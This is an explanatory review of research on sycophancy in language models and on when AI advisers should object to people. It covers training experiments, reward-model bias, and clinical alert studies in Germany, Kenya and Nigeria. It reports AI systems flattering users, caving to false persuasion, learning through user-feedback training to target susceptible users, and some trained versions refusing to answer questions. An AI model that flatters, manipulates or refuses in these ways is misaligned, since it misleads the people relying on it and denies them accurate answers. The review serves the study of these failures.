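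Before training, Llama-3.1-70B kept 55% of its right answers when another speaker pushed a wrong one, and accepted 62% of correct suggestions. After training only to resist, it kept 51% of its right answers and accepted just 14% of correct suggestions, partly because some versions of the model stopped answering questions. After balanced training, both to resist and to accept, it kept 80% of its right answers and accepted 69% of correct suggestions.

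To see what the training had taught, the researchers predicted when a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, would change its answer, and were right 96% of the time using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the rival one. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. In the formula for combining judgments, the model had learned to use its own probabilities but had learned nothing about the other speaker's reliability. A bus assistant trained this way would still reject 22:40 from someone reading the notice if that time seemed implausible enough.

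Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, applied a similar idea to 2,246 multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge or safety. A simulated user argued with the model for three turns by, for example, citing evidence, invoking experts or appealing to emotion. The user argued for a wrong answer if the model had started with the right one, and for the right answer otherwise. The researchers trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B only to resist false persuasion, and another, using a method they call Holistic DPO, to accept true corrections as well. They also tried prompting the model to weigh the evidence carefully.

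| Method | Knowledge: accepted a correction | Knowledge: gave up a right answer | Safety: accepted a correction | Safety: gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| Cautious prompt | 99% | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Resistance only | 14% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Holistic DPO | 89% | 74% | 70% | 14% |

Holistic DPO worked well on safety questions. If half the disagreements were of each kind, the model would end up right in 78% of them, up from 39% before training. On knowledge questions the figure would rise only from 51% to 58%, because the trained model still gave up three quarters of its right answers. The safe answer to a safety question was always correct, so the model may have learned to recognise safe answers more than to judge arguments. Its accuracy on these questions before any persuasion also rose from 72% to 89%.

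In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four models of three to eight billion parameters. They rewarded the models in some examples for keeping a right answer when a user merely insisted on a wrong one, and in others for correcting a wrong answer after reading a reference note. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B on only the first kind of example made it 33 percentage points less likely to abandon a right answer, but 54 points less likely to correct a wrong one. Balanced examples don't always improve both behaviours, but in this case training on both kinds made the model 26 points less likely to abandon a right answer and slightly more likely to correct a wrong one.

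That was one of the better results. Combined training failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets. Three of those failures were in Qwen3-8B, the model least likely to cave before training. The method may therefore do less for stronger assistants that already resist pressure, although the experiment included no large models.

### Can training teach an assistant whom to believe?

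If no reward depends on whether a source is reliable, training can't teach a model to tell good sources from bad ones. Yang and Yeung (2026) demonstrated this in *Resist, Update, Reject* by training Qwen2.5-7B to resist bare pressure and accept testimony, while varying the weight given to accepting testimony. At zero weight, the model accepted no claims from a reliable source and rejected 85% of those from a source no better than chance. At the highest weight, it accepted 97% of the reliable source's claims and rejected none of the unreliable source's. The untrained model had accepted 67% and rejected 52%, so training had weakened its ability to distinguish the two.

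Yang and Yeung then made the reward depend on the source's reliability. In their new examples, a source contradicts the model on a question with two possible answers and states its own accuracy. The model earns the reward for switching only if that accuracy exceeds its confidence in its own answer. If the source is right 75% of the time, the model should switch when it is 70% sure and keep its answer when it is 80% sure. The combination formula gives the same break-even rule for yes-or-no questions.

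After DPO on these examples, the model made the right choice 84% of the time, up from 64%. Explaining the rule in a prompt achieved 72%, and training the model to imitate correct replies achieved only 50%. The DPO-trained model also relied more on a source's accuracy than on its status. When a "senior expert" with an audited accuracy of 50% disagreed with it, the model kept its answer in 85% of cases, compared with 44% before training. It deferred somewhat too rarely, typically requiring a source to be about ten percentage points more reliable than the rule did.

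This is the closest existing experiment to learning to defer for chat, but it has a serious weakness. When a separate audit contradicted the source's claim about its own accuracy, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A user could get such an assistant to defer when it shouldn't by claiming to be 95% accurate.

A track record is harder to fake, but models may not learn to use one. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed a model two other AI agents' answers to five earlier questions, then their answers to a new one. One agent was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and rewarded only correct final answers. After this training, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 86.5% of a set of maths problems when it could see the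 agents' reasoning.

The researchers next swapped the agents' roles for the final question, so that the agent with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done far worse, but accuracy fell only to 81.1%. The model had learned to rely mostly on the content of the current answers rather than on who gave them.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to have the model assess the agents before it sees the new question, and to reward it separately for naming the reliable one. This enabled Qwen 3-4B to outperform a model about eight times its size that had no access to the agents' record. A chat assistant could similarly review a user's earlier claims before considering the disputed one, though few users will be as easy to classify as agents who are always right or always wrong.

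No published study appears to have varied the reliability of chat users during training. These experiments used simulated witnesses and AI agents as sources. The lessons may not transfer to users, because Kumar and Chopra found that models handle endorsements from users partly separately from those from sources. A direct test would use the five-part records above, with users whose accuracy varied by subject and whose messages gave only indirect evidence of that accuracy.

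### What if the person being contested gives the rating?

Chat companies can collect user ratings cheaply, but a user who has just been contradicted is a poor judge of whether the objection was right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can magnify even a modest preference for agreement. In the paper's model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors higher-reward replies, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

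Suppose an assistant endorses a false claim 20% of the time, and endorsing it earns one point more than correcting it. At $\beta=1$ the assistant endorses it 40% of the time, and at $\beta=2$, 65%. If it had started at 1%, it would reach only 3% and 7%, so an assistant that is already sure of the facts is less likely to end up endorsing the claim.

How much people favour agreement depends on whom researchers ask. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often because the user deserved agreement. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own messages, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment,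 which recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. This difference is what we would expect if people dislike being corrected about their own lives, though the collections differ in other ways too.

Ratings have other faults as training labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, describes users who give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The developers chose not to use these signals directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. An assistant trained on them might never ask the bus passenger which day they were travelling, because the question would receive no reward.

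A developer could treat a user's rating as a corrupted label for whether an objection was correct, and estimate how reliable it is. Suppose users approve of 40% of correct objections, 20% of mistaken ones and 80% of replies that wrongly agree with them. Training an assistant on ratings of objections against ratings of agreement would teach it flattery, but comparing ratings among objections would still help separate correct ones from mistaken ones. If 24 of 38 objections are correct, a thumbs-up raises the chance that an objection was right from 63% to 77%. The developer would need some conversations with checked answers to estimate these rates, which may differ between users.

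Giving an assistant more information about each user can do harm if approval remains the goal. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning on user feedback taught a model to target susceptible users when it could see their traits. An assistant can use the same evidence to judge who is reliable and who is easily flattered. Rewarding a pleasant manner can also make an assistant less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average.

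The obvious alternative is a grader the assistant hasn't contradicted. Many developers use a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions that each could answer correctly, after adding a user's right or wrong suggestion. The lowest rate of favouring wrong suggestions was 24%, from a model that favoured right ones 96% of the time. Another model favoured nearly all the right suggestions but also 58% of the wrong ones.

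Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by deleting one direction from each reward model's activations. They couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. Their test left out questions that the reward model got wrong, so it doesn't show whether these reward models would reward an assistant for learning something new from a user.

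A chat model with written grading instructions can also act as the judge, but the results depend on the instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write instructions for judging replies by values such as supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with instructions that favoured the value and, separately, with instructions that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with instructions favouring the values and 36.9% with instructions favouring their opposites, and the difference was in the same direction for every value. The researchers had picked values likely to cause problems; randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

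A grader that first determined whether the user's claim was valid was more successful, matching the majority human judgment on 92% of 299 replies. Independent graders can therefore do well when they have the facts, but in many conversations nobody has them.

### What if nobody has checked the answer?

Developers can avoid the problem by training on questions with known answers, such as trivia, mathematics and code that a computer can run. But these questions rarely depend on facts only the user has. An assistant trained on them may learn to spot a false claim about history and still handle the notice at the bus stop badly. Developers can partly address this by giving a simulated user a document the assistant can't see, and making the document correct in a known share of cases. Madras and colleagues similarly gave their simulated experts an extra fact.

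*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) trains a model without using the true answers, by scoring its replies with Bayesian Truth Serum, a rule designed for surveys. The model sees a true-or-false question with a user's opinion and produces 64 replies, each containing an answer and a guess at the percentage of people who would say "true". An answer is rewarded if it is more common among the 64 replies than predicted. If 60% of the replies answer "true" but every reply predicts 45%, each "true" gets $\ln(0.60/0.45)$, or 0.29, and each "false" gets $\ln(0.40/0.55)$, or −0.32. The model is also rewarded for accurate predictions.

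The idea is that replies with a different answer tend to include too low an estimate of how common the model's honest answer is. The honest answer therefore tends to appear more often than the average prediction, while an answer that merely copies the user lacks this advantage.

After training with Bayesian Truth Serum, SmolLM3-3B changed 4% of its answers to 100 test questions when it saw the user's opinion, down from 23%. Its accuracy when it saw the opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Training on artificial examples with known answers reduced the share of changed answers further, to 1%, with about one eightieth of the computation. Bayesian Truth Serum made little difference on these questions for three of the four other models. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full method, which the researchers' theory can't explain.

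Even where it works, the method rewards a model for reporting what it already believes, so it can't teach an assistant to learn from a user who knows more. The 4% figure also counts every changed answer as a failure, including any that went from wrong to right.

Waiting for the outcome is more promising for practical questions, since a passenger will eventually find out when the bus left. But people check some answers more often than others. Suppose users check half of the assistant's objections and only 5% of its agreements. Out of 100 mistakes of each kind, the developer would hear about 50 wrong objections and five wrong agreements, and training on those reports would teach the assistant to agree. If the developer knew the checking rates, it could correct for this by counting each reported objection twice and each reported agreement 20 times. Checking a random sample of conversations would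 be more dependable, but expensive.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) shows mathematically that uneven checking can produce sycophancy even if nobody rewards agreement. It considers a company that wants its model to look reliable to users who don't know how accurate the model is. If users check surprising answers more often and the company advertises high enough accuracy, the company benefits from shifting answers towards what users already believe. It benefits instead from making answers bolder than the evidence justifies if users check every answer equally. So removing user ratings from training would not remove every incentive to flatter.

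### Do simulated users teach the right lesson?

Simulated users let developers control who is right, which real conversations rarely allow. But the users in these experiments are easy to recognise as simulated. In Tan and colleagues' training data, every challenge opened by saying that "the correct answer is actually" a different one, and a language model wrote most of the arguments that followed. Nobody asked people whether the messages seemed natural or persuasive.

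A model can fail to apply what it has learned when the wording changes slightly. Yang and Yeung's model learned from sources that gave their reliability as a decimal. It still chose correctly 81% of the time when sources gave a percentage, but only 43% of the time when they said they had been right in about three of four similar cases. Real users are vaguer still, and say things like "I'm pretty sure" or "I take this bus all the time".

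Whether a model accepts a correction also depends on who appears to be speaking. Before any training, Ma and colleagues' four models corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer of their mistakes when the text of a reference note followed the words "I think" than when it was labelled as a note. An assistant trained on labelled notes may therefore give too little weight to the same facts in a user's own words.

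Developers could instead take real disagreements from chat logs and have researchers check who was right. Privacy limits what they can use, and the users in those logs were responding to an older assistant. If the new one objects more often, users will reply in ways that the logs don't contain, so developers would still need to test it with real people.

### What if the reply changes the user?

An assistant's reply can also affect what the user believes the next time they talk. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve people's long-term well-being, describes reports of users who became detached from reality while an assistant kept affirming their interpretations. Family members who read the conversations said the users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as evidence. These are individual reports, so they don't show how often this happens or how a timely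 objection would have changed the outcome.

Whether an assistant supports or contests a user's mistake can also affect its later answers through memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested memory systems that store earlier conversations. With one system, Zep, the assistant was sycophantic on 24.8% of moral questions if it had previously supported the user's mistake, and on 15.7% if it had pushed back. On science questions, the rates were 8.5% and 3.6%. Sycophancy fell sharply in every system when the user had also admitted the mistake.

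This feedback can distort what the training records show about a user's reliability. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time alone but often repeats what the assistant said earlier, which is right 80% of the time. Their record will overstate how accurate they are alone, and the assistant will give too much weight to claims they make independently. Developers can reduce the problem by recording a user's answer before the assistant replies and marking claims that repeat its earlier answers. They will miss some repeated claims, for example when the user heard the assistant's answer from a friend.

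Rewards could also cover more than the next reply. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' scoring already credits a reply for correct answers later in the conversation, and Tan and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for its accuracy at the end of a whole dialogue. Neither approach measures what a person believes a month later. To find out, a developer could randomly assign users to assistants that object more or less often, then ask them about the same facts weeks afterwards. Such a trial would be slow, and hard to justify for claims about insulin, where staying silent could kill a user.

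## What happens when the AI can object but the person decides?

A correct objection does no good if the person ignores it, and a mistaken one does no harm if they see through it. The value of objecting therefore depends on how people respond as well as on who is right. Suppose an assistant disputes a user's answer, and the user is wrong with probability $p$. A user who is wrong switches to a better answer with probability $a$ and gains $G$ by doing so. A user who is right gives up a good answer with probability $b$ and loses $L$. Reading the objection also has a cost in attention, $c$, whoever is right. Compared with staying silent, the expected value of objecting is

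$$V=p\,a\,G-(1-p)\,b\,L-c$$

Suppose a bus passenger believes the last bus leaves at 22:40, and there is a 40% chance that this is wrong. Missing the bus would mean a £30 taxi. Leaving dinner early for no reason would be as bad as losing £5, and reading the objection as bad as losing 50p. If passengers act on the objection 50% of the time when they are wrong and 20% of the time when they are right, objecting is worth £6.00 − £0.60 − £0.50, or £4.90. The assistant should therefore object even though the passenger is probably right. With these figures, it should object whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 9%.

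The answer changes when little is at stake. Suppose a user gets a film's release year wrong in passing, and knowing the right year would be worth 50p to them. If half of such users accept a correction, objecting gains at most 25p on average, which is less than the 50p worth of attention it takes up. The assistant should let the mistake go, even if it is certain of the right year.

The gap between $a$ and $b$ shows how well people tell good objections from bad ones. If $b$ is zero, a mistaken objection only wastes the user's time. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the user's judgment gives no protection against a mistaken assistant. When the stakes are also equal, objecting can help only if the user is more likely to be wrong than right.

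### Learning when to speak

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, suggests code in grey text when a programmer pauses. Reading a suggestion takes time even if the programmer rejects it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when showing one saves time overall. Under their assumptions, Copilot should stay silent if the chance that the programmer will accept is below

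$$P^*=\frac{\text{checking time}+\text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time after rejecting}-\text{editing time after accepting}}$$

Suppose checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, waiting for it 1 second, writing the code by hand 40 seconds and editing the suggestion 10 seconds. The threshold is then (5 + 1)/(40 − 10), or 20%. The formula doesn't account for a suggestion persuading someone to abandon a good answer, because it assumes that a programmer who accepts a suggestion will edit it until it works. That assumption is less safe for a user who accepts a false correction.

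The researchers couldn't predict well how long programmers would spend checking a suggestion, so they estimated only how likely programmers were to accept it and hid the suggestions that were very likely to be rejected. They tested this on records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions and accepted roughly a fifth. The system would have hidden 25% of the suggestions in the test data, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. Because the test used old records, it doesn't show whether anyone would have worked faster.

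Whether people want a suggestion also depends on what they are doing. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers had labelled their own activity, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of the acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%. A chat assistant usually lacks this kind of information too, such as whether a user is planning carefully or in a hurry.

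Mozannar and colleagues also found a danger in choosing suggestions by how likely people are to accept them. They used their acceptance model to score every possible opening stretch of the correct solution to each of 164 programming problems. When some of the code was already in place, the highest-scoring stretch covered no more than the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems, and was a single token in at least 40. An assistant rewarded for objections that users accept might similarly learn to correct users' spelling but not their false beliefs.

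### Learning when to ask

An assistant can also ask a question before deciding whether to object. *To Ask or Not to Ask* proposes a system called Learning to Ask, which has one model that answers alone and another that also uses information from an expert. The system asks the expert when doing so would reduce the expected error by more than a threshold, which depends on how many questions the designers allow.

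Under this rule, the system should ask about the cases where asking most reduces its chance of being wrong, which aren't always the cases it is least sure of. Suppose an assistant has a 45% chance of being wrong about one claim and a 25% chance of being wrong about another. Asking the user would lower the first chance to 40% and the second to 5%. If the assistant can ask only one question, it should ask about the second claim.

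The benefit of asking also depends on how much detail the expert gives in reply. In a test on about 4,400 chest X-rays, Learning to Ask did no better than learning to defer when the simulated expert only judged each patient healthy or not. When the expert instead gave a probability for each of four conditions, Learning to Ask gained up to about five percentage points. Part of that gain may have come from pooling opinions, because each probability was the share of several doctors who had reported that condition. The system also had to consult the expert on at least 95% of cases to beat both the expert alone and the machine alone. An assistant couldn't question a user that often, but it can ask where 22:40 came from, and it should learn more from that than from asking the user to repeat the time.

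In Learning to Ask, the machine still gives the final answer. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the person always decides. Its system, Modiste, starts with no record of the person. For each case it chooses a form of support, such as a model's prediction, a summary of experts' opinions or nothing. It then learns whether the person answered correctly, and gradually favours the support that has led to the person's fewest errors on similar cases. It also sometimes tries options it has seldom used.

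This approach measures the value of advice without estimating $a$ and $b$ separately. Advice changes the person's error rate from $p$ to $p(1-a)+(1-p)b$, an improvement of $pa-(1-p)b$. That is the value of an objection when both kinds of mistake count as one unit of loss and the attention it takes counts as zero. If seeing a model's answer lowers someone's error rate from 40% to 25% on biology questions but raises it from 20% to 30% on mathematics, the system should show them the answer for biology and withhold it for mathematics.

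In simulations, Modiste outperformed fixed policies for people who needed different support on different cases, and matched the best single form of support for others. Experiments with 80 people were broadly consistent with these results. But Modiste needs the correct answer after every case, which a chat assistant rarely has. Participants also saw whether they and the advice had been right, so they could learn when to rely on the advice.

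### An alert after the radiologist has decided

German breast cancer screening provides a large field test of an AI that objects only after a person has decided. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) first simulated the idea on old scans, with the AI deciding the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to radiologists. On scans from two screening sites that were new to the AI, the combination raised the share of cancers found by 2.6 percentage points and the share of healthy women correctly cleared by 1.0 point, compared with a single radiologist.

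The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, so an AI can improve on the results of a more accurate person if it intervenes only when it is confident. But the simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, which sets both $a$ and $b$ to 1, so it couldn't show what would happen if they could refuse.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites, of whom 260,739 were in the AI group. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either found something suspicious, a conference of at least three radiologists usually decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

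Before anyone read the scans, the AI labelled those that looked clearly normal. If it rated a scan highly suspicious, the software showed nothing unless the radiologist judged the scan clear. It then displayed an alert marking the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. The table shows what happened to these cases in the AI group.

| Stage | Number | Per 100 alerts shown |
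|---|---|---|
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | – |
| Radiologist cleared the scan and saw an alert | 2,233 | 100 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 | 24 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 9 |

Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. The alerts also led to 337 recalls in which doctors found no cancer. Alerts can be worthwhile when only one in 11 leads to a cancer diagnosis, because missing a cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary recall. The benefit is harder to judge for 61 of the 204 cancers, which were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so some of those women may have had treatment they didn't need.

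The alerts took little of the radiologists' time overall, since they appeared for only about one woman in 117. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds reading scans that the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds for scans it left unlabelled. Suspicious scans probably take longer to read anyway, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference.

Across the whole study, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The 204 cancers found through alerts are about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alerts could explain most of the increase.

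But PRAIM was an observational study, in which radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for scans labelled normal and switched to their usual software for the rest. As a result, 59.4% of scans in the AI group were labelled normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The researchers had to replace their original analysis with one that adjusted for the AI's label and for which radiologists had read the scan. The new analysis gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group.

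The finding that the AI didn't increase recalls depends heavily on the adjustment. Before it, cancer detection was 6.4 per 1,000 women with the AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were 44.5 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.4 without. Afterwards, the gap in detection was wider and recalls were slightly lower with the AI, at 37.4 compared with 38.3. The researchers also ran the same analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of only 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check can't rule out a moderate bias.

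Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the study doesn't show how many of those women had cancer. Some rejections will have spared healthy women a recall, while others may have left a cancer untreated. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up. Until those results are known, the 204 diagnoses measure the benefit of the accepted alerts, but not how often the AI was right.

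### One tool, two studies in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions during a visit. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. The tool, AI Consult, runs whenever a clinician finishes part of the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge. The clinician can then continue without changing anything.

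The timing of the alerts mattered. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first ran the model when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable changing it. Penda also had to raise the threshold for red alerts about missing medical history, because clinicians may start to ignore alerts that appear too often. In the formula, each unnecessary alert can lower $a$ for the next one.

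The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits, with AI Consult switched on for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, which works out at one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits.

Clinicians didn't respond much to the alerts at first. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved, and ran the model silently for the control group for comparison. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended this way. The rate among clinicians who saw the alerts fell to 20% only after Penda made the tool more reliable, arranged coaching by colleagues and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. In the first month, before most of this effort, the reduction in treatment errors was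 4.3%, which could have been due to chance.

Penda, which built the tool, ran the study with OpenAI, which funded it and supplied the model. The study also measured quality mainly from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could have been due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

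In a 2026 trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Their main outcome was patients' health, and they counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

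Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

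The records did improve. A panel of family doctors was more likely to rate the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes highly when clinicians had used the tool. The two studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest, as both found better records and neither found a clear benefit to patients. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician writes down, so for them $G$ is close to zero even when the objection is correct.

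The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored the other 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. That leaves 716 unjustified responses, but clinicians ignored only 232 alerts, so in at least 484 cases the panel faulted clinicians who had followed the advice fully or partly. In many of these cases, they had probably followed only part of it.

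Both studies used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models. A better model's objections would be right more often. But the advice clinicians received was already mostly sound, and they acted fully on only a fifth of it, so more accurate advice might not help patients much unless clinicians also responded to it better.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested advice from a language model on 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then received the model's comments and could revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient and treated them without using the model's advice. The doctor later compared the two versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which.

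The health workers said the advice had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed the drugs in 54% of plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate in the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The revised plans left out necessary drugs slightly less often but included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

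The effects on laboratory testing were mixed too. The advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. It also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, but only one of each came back positive. In one case, the model advised giving treatment only after a positive malaria test. The health worker deleted the test and kept the drug, and the patient did have malaria.

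The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the model's recommendations by whether they would bring the plan closer to the doctor's own. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient.

| Effect on the plan | Recommendations per patient | Share that health workers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the doctor's plan | 1.98 | 37% |
| Further from the doctor's plan | 1.32 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 19% |

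If the doctor's plan is correct, 37% and 34% are rough estimates of $a$ and $b$. The health workers barely distinguished helpful advice from unhelpful advice, even though the researchers had trained them to treat the model's advice as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. So leaving the decision to them did little to filter out the model's mistakes.

The doctors' plans were an imperfect standard, though. Academic doctors reviewed the notes for 59 patients, chosen because the clinic's doctor had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large change between the two versions. The share of plans in which the academics found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. For the same patients, the clinic's doctors saw a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The academics may have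 known more about its long-term risks, or the clinic's doctors may have known from talking to the patients that further treatment was unlikely to work.

This disagreement matters for AI Consult because the panels that found better diagnoses and treatment plans in Kenya also judged from written records. A model that reads and improves notes may seem more helpful to reviewers who see only the notes. Missing information could also explain some of the model's poor advice in Nigeria, since it had only what the health worker had recorded. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by giving it the doctor's description of the symptoms instead. Its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

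### What carries over to ordinary users?

The radiologists in Germany, the clinicians in Kenya and the health workers in Nigeria all had professional training, and many had colleagues who could catch a mistake. In PRAIM, the conference declined to recall the woman in 536 of the 1,077 cases where a radiologist accepted an alert. Someone at home who accepts a mistaken objection has no colleague to review the decision. An assistant can partly make up for this by suggesting a check that doesn't depend on its judgment. The bus passenger can look at the notice at the stop, and a user worried about a drug interaction can ask a pharmacist.

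Ordinary users may also find it harder to judge the objection. If health workers with a three-year diploma could hardly separate good medical advice from bad, most users will probably do no better on medical questions. When $a$ is close to $b$, protection against bad advice depends almost entirely on the assistant being right. But users often have better information about their own lives. The health workers were judging strangers' conditions, whereas a user knows which drugs they take and whether a planned dinner can be rescheduled.

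Penda needed managers, peer coaches and individual performance scores before its clinicians resolved many more red warnings, and it could make them acknowledge each one. Ordinary chat users get no coaching and can skip a warning without reading it. Penda's first month is therefore probably a better guide to how users will respond than its results after coaching, and a correct warning may not be enough to change what they do.

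Part of PRAIM's design does suit conversation. The radiologists had to reach their own judgment before they saw an alert, which made them less likely to copy the AI. A user who writes that the last bus leaves at 22:40 has also committed to an answer before the assistant objects. Chat also lets the user reply. If the user explains that the timetable changed last week, the assistant can withdraw its objection, whereas AI Consult's clinicians could respond only by changing the record.

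The frequency of the alerts is harder to copy. PRAIM's developers used old scans with known outcomes to set a threshold at which the AI would rate about 1.5% of scans highly suspicious. A chat assistant deals with thousands of kinds of claim and has known outcomes for few of them. It also has to weigh the stakes in each case, because a threshold low enough to catch dangerous mistakes about medicines would make it constantly correct people about films.

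Developers could test which objections are worth making with a silent mode like Penda's. The assistant would record every objection it would make but withhold a random share of the low-stakes ones, and the developer could later ask users what happened. For example, if users who saw an objection about catching a bus caught it no more often than users whose objection was withheld, those objections weren't worth the interruption, even if they were accurate.
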